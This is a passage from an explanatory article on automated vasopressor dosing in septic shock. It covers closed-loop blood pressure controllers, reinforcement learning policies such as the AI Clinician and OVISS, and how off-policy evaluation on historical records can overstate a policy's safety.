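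Over the next two hours, the typical patient on the controller spent 80% of the time in the target range of 80–90 mmHg, compared with 42% for the typical patient under a nurse. Time below 80 mmHg was 1% with the controller and 26% with nurses. These differences are large, but the target is well above normal practice, and Coeckelenbergh and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses may have been used to aiming lower. Three quarters of the nurses' patients spent no more than about five minutes of the two hours below 65 mmHg, the usual target in septic shock, so there was little room for improvement at that level, although the controller did reduce the time further.

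Major complications occurred in 50% of the patients on the controller and 44% of those managed by nurses, and minor complications occurred in 65% and 52%, respectively. With so few patients, these differences could easily be due to chance. In any case, two hours of steadier blood pressure would be unlikely to change the course of a liver transplant.

The trial of patients after heart surgery is more relevant to septic shock because it used a target of 65–75 mmHg. It also lasted two hours, and Desebbe and colleagues published it in 2022 as *Control of Postoperative Hypotension Using a Closed-Loop System for Norepinephrine Infusion*. Felippe and colleagues reported that patients in comparable trials spent under 2% of the time in hypotension with automatic control and 12–26% with manual control, so the advantage of automatic control over nurses does not depend entirely on an unusually high target.

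It is uncertain whether that advantage helps patients, even in surgery, where researchers have studied blood pressure most closely. *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* (Baykuziyev, Khan and colleagues, 2023) cites a trial by Futier and colleagues in which keeping the pressure within 10% of each patient's usual level reduced organ dysfunction after surgery. But in two randomised trials published in October 2025, neither personal pressure targets nor earlier treatment of low pressure improved outcomes, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025). Neither trial used a closed loop, but both tested the assumption behind one, that better blood pressure control during an operation reduces complications afterwards.

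### How much carries over to sepsis

The surgical trials establish that software can read a patient's arterial line, control a pump and keep the pressure in a narrow range. Surgery is in some ways a hard test, since a cut, a clamp or a change in anaesthetic can move the pressure within seconds. But septic shock lasts longer and differs in many other ways.

Patients in the three non-septic intensive care trials spent a total of about 116 hours on automatic control, and the 19 patients at Avicenne spent roughly 500. A two-hour trial includes few nursing handovers or syringe changes. Automatic control can work for days, however. Baykuziyev and colleagues describe a 1977 system in which an 8-bit microprocessor controlled a drug that lowers blood pressure, with brief interruptions, for six days until the patient could rely on tablets. But that patient needed blood pressure lowered rather than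 raised, and one success is little evidence of how often such a system would fail.

Septic patients also respond less to norepinephrine. In the abdominal surgery trial, patients on the controller received about 9 µg/min on average, which held their MAP near 88 mmHg. The automatic group at Avicenne started at about 57 µg/min, with an average MAP of 59 mmHg. A controller tuned on surgical patients would therefore probably raise the dose too slowly in early septic shock, and increasing its gains could cause overshoot as the patient recovered.

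Supervision was much closer in the surgical trials. An anaesthetist stays with the patient throughout an operation, and in the trial by Coeckelenbergh and colleagues, an investigator also stayed in the room for safety whenever the controller was running. Felippe and colleagues describe a system for heart surgery that controlled four drugs at once and kept the MAP within 20% of target for 79% of the operation, compared with 66% under manual control. It needed extensive preparation and continuous oversight. The Avicenne researchers were on call instead of at the bedside, which is more like how a hospital would use such a device.

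The greatest difference is the cause of the low pressure. Baykuziyev and colleagues list the conditions for closed-loop control with drugs like norepinephrine. One is that the pressure changes mainly because the vessels relax or tighten, with little influence from blood volume or the strength of the heart. Anaesthesia often produces this state, and the abdominal surgery team also used fluid to optimise the heart's output. Many patients in early septic shock are not in this state, including the woman with pneumonia, whose heart was weak.

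Patients who have had their fluid and are coming off norepinephrine fit that condition better. They are also the group Merouani and colleagues came closest to studying, so weaning is the best-supported use, although the evidence comes from 19 people treated two decades ago. No randomised trial provides evidence for the first six hours of septic shock.

### No product on the market and no successor trial

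As of early December 2026, no company appears to have permission to sell an automatic vasopressor controller in the United States or Europe. Approvals in Asia are harder to rule out, but no company has widely publicised one. *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, by Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann, described closed-loop infusion in general as a research tool with an uncertain balance of risk and benefit. That description still holds for vasopressors.

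Perceptive Medical has said the most of any company about its plans. In the investor pitch *Joe Rinehart, Perceptive Medical*, Rinehart (2024) used septic shock as his example of a condition in which nurses still adjust the pump by hand, although his group's randomised trials enrolled other kinds of patient. He said the device would need full premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, and that he hoped to have the agency's permission for an American trial by the end of 2024. *Perceptive Medical*, a profile by the military medical technology consortium MTEC that was online in October 2026, lists no approval.

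The company has a Breakthrough designation, which gives a developer easier access to the FDA during development but not permission to sell. Under its *Breakthrough Devices Program*, the FDA publicly lists a designated device only after authorising it for sale.

Hospitals can already buy software that predicts low blood pressure and leaves the response to the clinician. The best-known product, the Hypotension Prediction Index, analyses the pressure wave to give a score from 0 to 100, with an alert above 85. BD (2025), an American device maker, sells a monitor with similar predictive algorithms. The benefit of even this software is unproven. The *PeriOperative Quality Initiative (POQI) international consensus statement on perioperative arterial pressure management* describes a small trial in which the index reduced low blood pressure and a larger one in which it did not.

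No trial of automatic vasopressor control specifically in sepsis appears to have begun or reported since 2024. The closest is an earlier pilot at the Free University of Brussels, in which ten intensive care patients, possibly including some with sepsis, were to spend two hours on a closed loop. *Computer Assisted Vasopressor Titration in Critically Ill Patients*, the pilot's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, lists it as completed but gives no results. The researchers excluded anyone with atrial fibrillation, a common complication of septic shock, so even good results would not apply to many of the patients who need vasopressors most.

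Current trials of vasopressors in septic shock test timing, not automation. Syfrah, a trial directory, lists a 600-patient study comparing norepinephrine with a placebo within an hour of diagnosis, with dose changes every 15 minutes under a written protocol. Decentrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* describes a 300-patient pilot at the Cleveland Clinic that uses software in the medical record to assign patients to early or standard vasopressin. The software does not control the infusion pump.

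## How reinforcement learning derives a dosing policy from records

Every controller in those trials worked towards a pressure that a person had chosen. Software that chooses the treatment itself needs a rule for when to give fluid, when to raise the vasopressor, and how much of each to give. Nobody has managed to write that rule, so researchers have tried to extract it from past patients' records. They usually use reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning that searches for the decisions with the highest expected long-run reward.

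In *Data-driven decision support for individualised cardiovascular resuscitation in sepsis*, Catling, Nagendran and colleagues searched the literature up to September 2021 and found 73 studies of systems that learn from data to guide this treatment. Twenty-six used reinforcement learning, all of them to recommend fluids and vasopressors. Most of the 73 tested a system only on past records similar to those it had learned from. Only four systems had reached trials that affected care, and three of those either learned very little from data or kept within known physiology.

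### States, actions, rewards and policy

Reinforcement learning treats a patient's care as a series of decisions. A state summarises the patient's condition at the time of a decision, and an action is the treatment for the next interval. A reward is a number that the designers assign to an outcome, such as +100 for survival and −100 for death. A policy assigns an action to each state.

If only survival earns a reward, almost every dose earns nothing at the time. The algorithm therefore estimates the total reward that will eventually follow from each action in each state. This estimate is called Q:

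Q(s,a) = r + γ·E[max Q(s′,a′)]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and r is the immediate reward. The next state is s′, and max Q(s′,a′) is the value of the best action available there. E is the average over the possible next states, weighted by their probability. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less.

Take an invented state with low pressure and high lactate. The algorithm currently values more fluid at 55 and more vasopressor at 50, so its policy is to give fluid. It then updates the value of the vasopressor. In the records, 70% of patients who received more vasopressor in this state moved to a better one, where the best action is worth 80. The other 30% moved to a worse state, where the best action is worth 20. No patient died or went home during the interval, so r is 0. With γ at 0.99:

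Q = 0 + 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20) = 61.4

Increasing the vasopressor now has a higher value than giving fluid, so the policy for this state changes. The new value also affects the value of every state that can lead to this one, so the algorithm repeats the calculation across all states until the policy stops changing.

The 70% and the 30% are the only medical knowledge in this example. If doctors mostly raised the vasopressor dose in patients who were already likely to recover, the algorithm would attribute their recovery to the higher dose.

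### Inside the AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built the best-known policy of this kind from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They trained it on four-fifths of the admissions and used the rest to choose among candidate models. The method had five steps:

1. They cut up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour blocks. They described each block with 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, blood tests and treatment.
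2. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar values, which became the states. Two extra states represented death and discharge.
3. They divided fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, starting at none, which made 25 combinations. The highest levels were more than 530 ml of fluid in four hours and more than 0.45 µg/kg/min of vasopressor.
4. They counted how often each combination had led from one state to another and discarded any transition that occurred fewer than five times. This restricted the policy to treatments that doctors had used reasonably often.
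5. The algorithm found the policy with the highest expected reward, counting +100 for a patient alive at 90 days and −100 for a death.

The researchers built 500 models in this way and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units.

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors in this second database gave. Under its policy, patients would have been on a vasopressor 30% of the time instead of 17%. The doctors' vasopressor doses were close to the recommended ones 58% of the time, and their fluid doses 36% of the time. When the vasopressor doses differed, the doctors gave less in three cases out of four.

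Komorowski and colleagues evaluated the AI Clinician by off-policy evaluation, which uses records of patients treated under one policy to predict how another would perform. They estimated the value of its policy at 84.5 and that of the doctors' decisions at 56.9, on the scale from −100 to +100. If we ignore the discount, these values correspond to survival rates of about 92% and 78%, a gain of about 14 percentage points. This estimate is probably too optimistic. Most large trials of blood pressure targets or fluid volumes have found much smaller differences in mortality, although the OPTPRESS trial found a gap of almost 11 points between two blood pressure targets. Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations, but those patients may have been easier to treat.

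The researchers did not claim that the policy was ready for patients, although the paper's title refers to optimal strategies. They called for clinical trials and envisioned software that would suggest treatments through the medical record and leave the judgement to doctors. In a follow-up paper, *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, they described the policy's output more modestly as "useful recommendations towards optimal treatment decisions".

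### What the design leaves out

Between two and six o'clock, the MAP of the woman with pneumonia ranged from 54 to 67 mmHg. The AI Clinician would have used a single average for those four hours. Her doctor based the treatment on a leg raise and an ultrasound of the heart, neither of which is a vital sign or a blood test. The doctor then chose dobutamine, which the AI Clinician could not have recommended even with perfect data on her condition, because the drug is not among its 25 actions.

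The AI Clinician also bases each recommendation only on the patient's current state. Two patients in the same group receive the same recommendation, even if one is recovering and the other is deteriorating. Catling and colleagues warn that this can make recommendations inconsistent and note that later systems usually include the patient's recent history in the state.

Choosing a reward also involves a compromise. Survival at 90 days matters to patients, but each patient provides only one such result, weeks after the doses that may have influenced it. Some designers therefore add faster rewards, such as a fall in lactate or an improvement in the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems. These make learning easier, but a policy can improve a score without helping patients live longer or better.

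### OVISS and a single decision about vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), used an algorithm for the much narrower task of deciding each hour, for up to five days, whether a patient on norepinephrine should start vasopressin. The algorithm's reward combined hospital survival, blood pressure, lactate, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose.

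The algorithm learned its rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. The researchers tested the rule on 628 more patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from three other datasets, covering 227 hospitals. In those three datasets, the rule would have used vasopressin far more often than the doctors did.

| In the outside datasets | Doctors | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
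| Median time from onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point | 0.37 µg/kg/min | 0.20 µg/kg/min |
| Median lactate at that point | 3.6 mmol/L | 2.5 mmol/L |

The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (plausible range 9% to 27%) when care matched the rule than when it differed. If following the rule caused the difference, it would lower a patient's risk of death from 40% to about 35%. The odds of needing dialysis were about half as high when care matched the rule, but the odds of needing a ventilator were the same.

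Those figures come from observational data, and the researchers could not adjust for factors missing from it, including the source of the infection and how soon doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess. They calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association with mortality if it changed both the likelihood of following the rule and the risk of death by about 46%. An effect of that size is plausible in patients this sick.

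The result also depended on how the researchers set up the problem. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or weighted every part of the reward equally. Physiology does not determine the step length or the weights, so a finding that loses significance under a reasonable alternative is weak support for automatic treatment.

Still, a narrow rule is easier to test than a policy with 25 actions. A rule that starts vasopressin in 87% of patients is close to starting it early in almost everyone, which a randomised trial can test without any AI. The Cleveland Clinic's pilot of early against standard vasopressin is a step towards such a trial. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that their rule needs randomised trials before doctors use it at the bedside. The rule also does not cover the dose of vasopressin or when to stop it.

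### Shorter steps and continuous doses

Researchers use four-hour time steps more from habit than from evidence. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier studies, ten of which used only four-hour steps. Long steps can hide rapid changes and make it unclear whether a dose came before or after a fall in blood pressure.

Sun and Tang tested how much the length of the time step matters by training policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays. With one of their two training methods, the one- and two-hour policies were the best and most stable overall, but the other method showed no consistent pattern. The differences were small. With the better method, the policies had estimated scores of about 91 to 98 out of 100, while the doctors in the records scored 94.

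Shorter steps also make a policy harder to evaluate. Each extra decision is another chance for the policy to depart from what the doctors did, and the records contain little evidence about courses of treatment that nobody followed. The test set held roughly 2,750 stays, but the estimate for the one-hour policy, tested at one-hour steps, had the statistical weight of only about 48 stays. The estimate for the eight-hour policy, tested at eight-hour steps, had the weight of 306.

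*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) uses neither fixed time steps nor fixed dose levels. Its policy chooses when to reassess the patient and how to treat until then, with doses taking any value within a permitted range. To keep the patient within a safety limit between assessments, the method requires a margin at each one. For example, if the lactate limit is 8.5 mmol/L and lactate could rise by 1.5 mmol/L before the next assessment, it must be no higher than 7.0 mmol/L now.

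The test used a simulated patient modelled mainly on one person's records. With eight assessments per run, the policy stayed within the safety limit after an initial period in all 500 runs. The same algorithm with equally spaced assessments did so in only 0.6% of runs. Two algorithms with flexible timing but no safety constraint did so in 26% and 3% of runs, so flexible timing was not enough by itself. The gap between the first two results may depend heavily on this particular simulated patient. The researchers also replaced the calculated margin with a constant one because the calculated one made training unstable.

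### Safety rules and formal checks

A policy that learns from records can overestimate the value of a treatment that doctors rarely gave. In *Delphi*, Tao, Qin and colleagues try to prevent this by combining the learned values with explicit rules. One example rule recommends a medium vasopressor dose if MAP is low and lactate is high. For a patient with a MAP of 55 mmHg and a lactate of 3.8 mmol/L, the system scores the two conditions at 0.9 and 0.7. Multiplying the scores gives 0.63, and a confidence weight of 0.8 reduces the rule's support for that dose to about 0.5. The system then weighs this support against the learned value of each action.

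Some rules come from clinical guidelines, and others come from a neural network trained on the same kind of records. The network's rules can repeat the errors that the rules are meant to prevent. The system also learns the confidence weights during training, so it can reduce a rule's influence. The rules are therefore a much weaker safeguard than a maximum dose programmed into a pump.

Eight intensive care physicians, who did not know which treatments came from the system, rated its recommendations about 10% higher for safety than the treatments past doctors gave. A language model writes the explanation for each recommendation but does not choose the dose. These ratings are encouraging, but Nagendran and colleagues found that doctors' opinions of an explanation poorly predicted its effect on their prescribing.

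Formal verification is a stricter check, in which a program called a model checker follows every possible path through a model's states and calculates the exact probability of each outcome. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies it to a public benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records, with 717 states and the same 25 dose combinations. In this benchmark, the best possible policy gives a survival rate of 87.5% and the worst 63.3%.

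Gross then trained a neural network that reached the 87.5% maximum. During training, a "shield" checked each action and replaced any that fell short of the best available. This worked because the model checker had already calculated the best actions. At the bedside nobody has a list of the best actions, so a shield would have to enforce simpler rules, such as a maximum dose.

The network achieved a perfect score, but in 93.4% of states, the input that most influenced its choice was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. It may have learned mainly to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This strategy works in the benchmark, where past doses and the patient's condition are closely linked, but it could fail in a hospital where doctors prescribe differently.

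The checker can also calculate specific safety figures, such as how often a policy would withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure. But the results are exact only for the benchmark, whose transition probabilities were estimated from patients treated between 2001 and 2012. The benchmark's creators say nobody should use it to guide medical practice.

### Language models as dosing policies

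A general language model is trained on text about sepsis, but that text doesn't show how a particular patient will respond to a particular dose. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to fill this gap with a simulator trained on hospital records. Its system, SepsisAgent, is a small language model that proposes several of the 25 dose combinations, uses the simulator to predict the patient's response to each, and chooses one. Each decision takes about six seconds, but decisions are still four hours apart.

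Access to the simulator did not reliably help general models. With it, the score of Google's Gemini-3-Flash fell from 8.2 to 4.1 on one estimate of policy value but rose from 9.1 to 10.0 on another. Wu and colleagues think such models rely too heavily on short-term improvements in the simulation. They therefore trained SepsisAgent first to predict outcomes, then to imitate doctors' choices with the simulator's help, and finally by having it practise on simulated patients.

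In a comparison with other policies on 725 past episodes, SepsisAgent ranked first on two of three estimates of value and second on the third. Extreme underdoses and overdoses made up 0.22% of its choices, compared with 0.54% of the doctors' recorded choices. It also complied with the 2021 sepsis guidelines 98% of the time, compared with 95% for the doctors, but its training had penalised breaches of those guidelines. The 2026 guidelines have since replaced them.

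The policies sometimes ranked differently on the three estimates. The AI Clinician scored far above the doctors on one estimate (9.9 against 5.3) and slightly below them on another (9.9 against 10.8). No doctor used SepsisAgent and no patient received its doses, so the study gives little indication of how it would perform at the bedside.

### Putting a policy above a controller

A learned policy cannot replace a feedback controller. If engineers connected the AI Clinician to a pump, the vasopressor would run at one rate for each four-hour block. A patient whose blood pressure dropped to 45 mmHg ten minutes into a block would wait almost four hours for a response. One-hour steps would shorten the wait but still be far too slow for a drug that acts within minutes. A feedback controller reacts in time, but it cannot decide whether the patient needs fluid, dobutamine or a different target.

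Designers could combine the learned policy with a feedback controller. Every hour or so, the policy would use the patient's record to set a MAP target and a maximum norepinephrine dose, and perhaps issue an instruction to start vasopressin. The controller would then adjust norepinephrine every few seconds to hold the target. Wang and colleagues' method already has this structure, because its upper policy selects a feedback rule that keeps adjusting treatment and sets how long the rule runs before the next assessment.

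The existing sepsis policies would need changes to fit into such a system. The AI Clinician recommends doses, not targets. To learn targets, it would need records of the pressure each doctor was aiming for as well as the pressure the patient reached. The OVISS rule would fit more easily, since the controller could keep adjusting norepinephrine while the rule was used to determine when to start vasopressin. But the controller's gains might need lowering each time vasopressin was started.

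In a stacked system, the learned policy would influence treatment more than the controller, even though it acted far less often. Suppose it raised the woman's target from 65 to 75 mmHg. If each extra 1 mmHg required 0.01 µg/kg/min, the controller would add 7 µg/min of norepinephrine, putting more strain on her weak heart. It would hold 75 mmHg and record almost no error. More patients died at the higher target in OPTPRESS, but a controller could have had equally low error in either group.

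People chose the targets in all the trials of automatic control in patients, so those trials would provide no evidence that the policy's targets were safe. The designers could instead require a doctor to approve each new target before the controller used it. With one decision an hour, this would barely slow the system.

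## Why good scores on past records do not show that a policy is safe

Almost all the evidence for learned dosing policies comes from records of patients whose doctors did not use them. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 45 had tested their policies only on historical data. Two used a simulator, and three ran a trial in people.

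A policy can score well on historical data and still harm patients. Often very few past patients received the treatment the policy recommends, and doctors' reasons for choosing a dose can make a helpful drug look harmful.

### How importance sampling scores an untried policy

The commonest form of off-policy evaluation is importance sampling. Researchers look for past patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done, and they count those patients more heavily. Each patient's weight is a product over all the decisions in the record:

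w = [π(a₁|s₁) ÷ b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) ÷ b(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy would choose action a in state s, and b(a|s) is the probability that the doctors would. Suppose the policy always recommends one dose in a given state, and doctors gave that dose to half of the patients in that state. A patient who received it has a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 for that step, because she counts for both herself and a similar patient who received a different dose. A patient who received any other dose has a ratio of zero. Since the formula multiplies each patient's ratios together, a single zero removes that patient from the calculation.

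The policy's estimated value is then usually a weighted average of the outcomes:

estimated value = Σ(w × outcome) ÷ Σw

A few patients with large weights can dominate this average. Researchers measure the problem with the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would carry the same amount of information:

effective sample size = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

If five patients have weights of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the effective sample size is 14² ÷ 104, or about 1.9. With survival counted as +100 and death as −100, the policy scores 100 if all five survive and −43 if only the patient with the weight of 10 dies.

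### How quickly the matching patients run out

The AI Clinician's records cover up to 72 hours per patient in four-hour steps, or up to 18 decisions. If doctors chose the recommended dose 80% of the time at each step, about 1.8% of patients (0.8¹⁸) would have received it at all 18 steps, or about 308 of the 17,083 admissions in the Boston data. Only a fifth of those admissions were held back from training, which would leave about 62 matching patients for a fair test. If doctors chose the recommended dose 40% of the time, only about one patient in 15 million would match at every step.

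Matches are spread less evenly across real patients than in this calculation. Treatment may match the policy at every step for a patient who needs no vasopressor and little fluid, but it almost never will for a patient in severe shock, whose doctors change the dose repeatedly. Short stays also match more easily because they contain fewer decisions.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured the effect on a policy much like the AI Clinician. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Those 25 had typically stayed for 3.7 time steps, compared with 13 for all patients. The effective sample size by the formula above can't exceed the number of patients with a weight above zero, so it was at most about 25. Only 167 patients had a weight above zero even for a policy that always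 chose the doctors' most common action, which is as close to ordinary practice as a fixed policy can get.

Researchers can use more of the data by building a statistical model of how patients respond and running the policy inside it. That produced a different error, an implausibly high score. With the reward and discount that Gottesman and colleagues used, a policy under which nobody died would score about 50 for stays of average length. The model gave the learned policy about 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays.

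Another way is to soften the policy. Sun and Tang, who compared time steps of one to eight hours, scored a version of each policy that followed its own recommendation 90% of the time and otherwise chose as the doctors would. A mismatch then multiplies a patient's weight by 0.1 instead of zero. More patients then contribute to the score, but three mismatches still cut a patient's weight by a factor of 1,000. The score also applies to the softened policy, which nobody intends to use in exactly that form.

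Among the candidate policies in that study, scores were close to the maximum of 100 when the effective sample size was small and fell as it grew, so the highest scores rested on the least evidence. One policy, trained with eight-hour steps and tested on two-hour steps, scored 96.9 against the doctors' 94.1, but its effective sample size was 2.2. The researchers flagged that result as unreliable, but readers could not tell this from the score alone.

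Small samples are especially likely to miss rare harm. Suppose a policy makes a mistake that kills one patient in 100. With an effective sample size of 48, which Sun and Tang obtained for one-hour decisions, the test would have roughly a 60% chance of including no such death. Longer steps raise the effective sample size by merging decisions, but the average over a longer step can look acceptable even when one hour within it was dangerous.

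### The policy that never treats anyone

The same filter can make a terrible policy look excellent. Gottesman and colleagues tested a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, and it scored higher than both the doctors and the learned policy under one standard form of importance sampling. The only patients whose care matched this policy were those whose doctors had seen no need for either treatment, and most of them survived.

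This point was central to an early dispute over the AI Clinician. In 2019, Russell Jeter and three colleagues published a critique questioning whether the system had learned optimal treatment. Using data from 5,366 patients, they found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors did. They also objected to the system's four-hour time steps and to its recommendations of vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure. For one patient, whose blood pressure stayed near 50 mmHg for hours, their own version of the software recommended doses they considered wrong.

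Komorowski and colleagues replied that the critics had built a different model on a much smaller group of patients, all of whom had received both fluid and vasopressors, and that a single patient proves little. Those are fair objections. On the no-drug policy, they argued that a bias towards healthy patients would have led the AI Clinician to recommend no treatment, whereas it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This shows that the AI Clinician had not simply learned to do nothing, but its score could still be unsound because it also depended on the patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that their method can be biased.

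They also defended the policy as cautious because in 513 of the 750 states it recommended an action that doctors had taken more than 5% of the time. This restriction keeps the software from recommending untried treatments. But if doctors take the recommended action 5% of the time in one state and 5% of the time in the next, only one patient in 400 receives both. A policy can therefore recommend only familiar actions and still produce a course of treatment that hardly anyone has received.

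The other evidence for the AI Clinician was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses came closest to its recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues had already plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses for a similar policy, and the graph looked just as persuasive. They then plotted it for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Most of the recommended doses were small, so the gap was large mainly in patients who had received a lot of drug, who were also the most likely to die.

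Averaging made the AI Clinician's graph even harder to interpret. Komorowski and colleagues pointed out that a patient who received a litre more fluid than the policy recommended, and later a litre less, counted as a perfect match.

The critics and developers of the AI Clinician disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Komorowski and two of his co-authors on the system had also signed the 2018 warning about evaluation. In their reply to Jeter, they wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients in a closed loop.

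### How a helpful drug comes to look harmful

Unlimited records would solve the problem of small samples, but the policy could still be wrong. Doctors give more treatment to patients who look sicker, and those patients die more often whatever they receive. This confounding by severity misleads an algorithm whenever the data omit something the doctor noticed about the patient's condition.

In a hypothetical example, 2,000 patients have identical records, with the same age, a MAP of 58 mmHg and a lactate of 4 mmol/L. Half of them have mottled skin, which the doctors can see but nobody records. The doctors give a higher vasopressor dose to most of the mottled patients and a lower dose to most of the others. The higher dose helps patients with and without mottling.

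| Patients | Dose | Number | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mottled skin | Higher | 800 | 320 (40%) |
| Mottled skin | Lower | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Normal skin | Higher | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| Normal skin | Lower | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All, as the record has them | Higher | 1,000 | 330 (33%) |
| All, as the record has them | Lower | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

An algorithm with access only to the last two rows would learn to give the lower dose. Importance sampling would support that choice, predicting 18% mortality if everyone received the lower dose and 33% if everyone received the higher one. True mortality would be 30% with the lower dose and 22.5% with the higher one.

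Collecting 20 million such records would reduce the statistical uncertainty in those percentages but leave the percentages themselves unchanged. A more cautious algorithm would not help either, because it steers a policy away from treatments that doctors rarely gave, and here doctors gave each dose to 1,000 patients.

Checking the model against overall mortality would not expose the error, because a model built from these records would reproduce the overall death rate, 25.5%, exactly. Komorowski and colleagues ran this kind of check on the AI Clinician by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' usual treatment. The simulated death rate was 22.47% and the real one was 22.5%. This confirms that the model describes what happened under the doctors, but not that it can predict what would happen under another policy.

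Learned sepsis policies show signs of this bias. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their policy tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated the almost untried alternative more highly. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, also found that reinforcement learning was biased against aggressive treatment. They changed the learning method to reduce the bias and had the software offer several options, each with a confidence level. Such methods can adjust for differences in severity only if the data capture them, so they cannot account for mottled skin that nobody recorded.

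Caution helps when the misleading treatment is rare, as minimal treatment of the sickest patients was. Researchers can also add measurements to the patient's state so that fewer of the doctor's reasons are missing. But as Gottesman and colleagues explain, no statistical test can confirm that the data include every factor that influenced both the dose and the outcome. People who know how doctors treat the disease have to make that judgement.

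### Copying the end of treatment

Confounding can also make treatment look helpful. When the family and doctors agree that further treatment is futile, staff reduce the vasopressor and focus on comfort. In the data, this can look like a decision to lower the dose as the patient gets worse.

Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, tested whether software copies this pattern. They altered a patient's measurements and observed how two models trained to choose sepsis treatment changed their recommended doses. One model lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, the opposite of what resuscitation guidelines would suggest. The other, which had several safeguards, including a training method that discourages unfamiliar actions, responded consistently with the guidelines.

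Two standard scores could not detect the fault. One measures how closely a model's doses match the doctors' doses, so a model scores well for copying doctors even when they are withdrawing care. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, trains another model on the same records to predict the policy's long-run reward, so anything misleading in the records also distorts the prediction.

Altering one measurement at a time is an easy way to find a dangerous policy before anyone uses it. Passing the test is weaker evidence of safety, because it shows only that the policy moves doses in the direction guidelines favour. A policy that raised norepinephrine when the lactate of the woman with pneumonia rose would have passed, although the extra dose would have strained her weak heart.

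Past records may also contain less about the effects of dosing than their size suggests. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) reports preliminary results in which adding information on doctors' actions did not significantly improve predictions of changes in the severity of sepsis. The researchers suspected that the actions and outcomes in the data varied too little. If doctors treat similar patients in similar ways, the patient's condition already predicts the treatment, and an algorithm has few comparisons from which to learn what a different dose would do.

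### When the state already contains the effect of the dose

Some errors come from how researchers prepare the data, and these are easier to correct. A policy needs to learn from the patient's condition before each treatment. But when researchers average measurements over a four-hour block and pair them with the doses given in that block, many of the measurements were taken after the dose.

Suppose 20 patients arrive with a MAP of 54 mmHg and, for simplicity, that there is no confounding. Ten receive norepinephrine at once, and two of them die. The other ten receive none, and four die, so the comparison favours the drug.

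Suppose the drug works in seven of the ten treated patients, raising their average MAP over the block to 66 mmHg, and all seven survive. In the other three, the pressure hardly moves, and two die. If the database uses the block's average as the patient's state, it will record the seven successes under "MAP 66" and only the three failures under "MAP 54". At low pressure, it will show that two of three treated patients died, compared with four of ten untreated ones. The algorithm will learn to withhold norepinephrine from patients with low blood pressure, because the only treated patients in its low-pressure data are those in whom the drug failed.

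A test set prepared in the same way will also be missing the successes from the low-pressure state, so the policy that withholds the drug will score well. But at the bedside, the software would receive the pressure measured before treatment. If it withheld the drug from ten new patients like these, four would die instead of two.

In May 2026, Tang and colleagues reported that about 80% of past studies had misaligned states and actions in this way, and that the resulting policy made inappropriate recommendations in nearly half of the patient states. Agreement between studies therefore offers little reassurance, because many of them could have inherited the error along with a shared method of preparing the data.

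The usual correction is to take the patient's state from one block and the treatment from the next. Sun and Tang did this, so their comparison of time steps is free of the error. But the correction can introduce a different error. The nurse raised the norepinephrine because the blood pressure of the woman with pneumonia fell to 61 mmHg at 2:35. If a block runs from two o'clock to six, the corrected data pair that increase with measurements from before two and place the drop after it, so the drop looks like a result of the higher dose.

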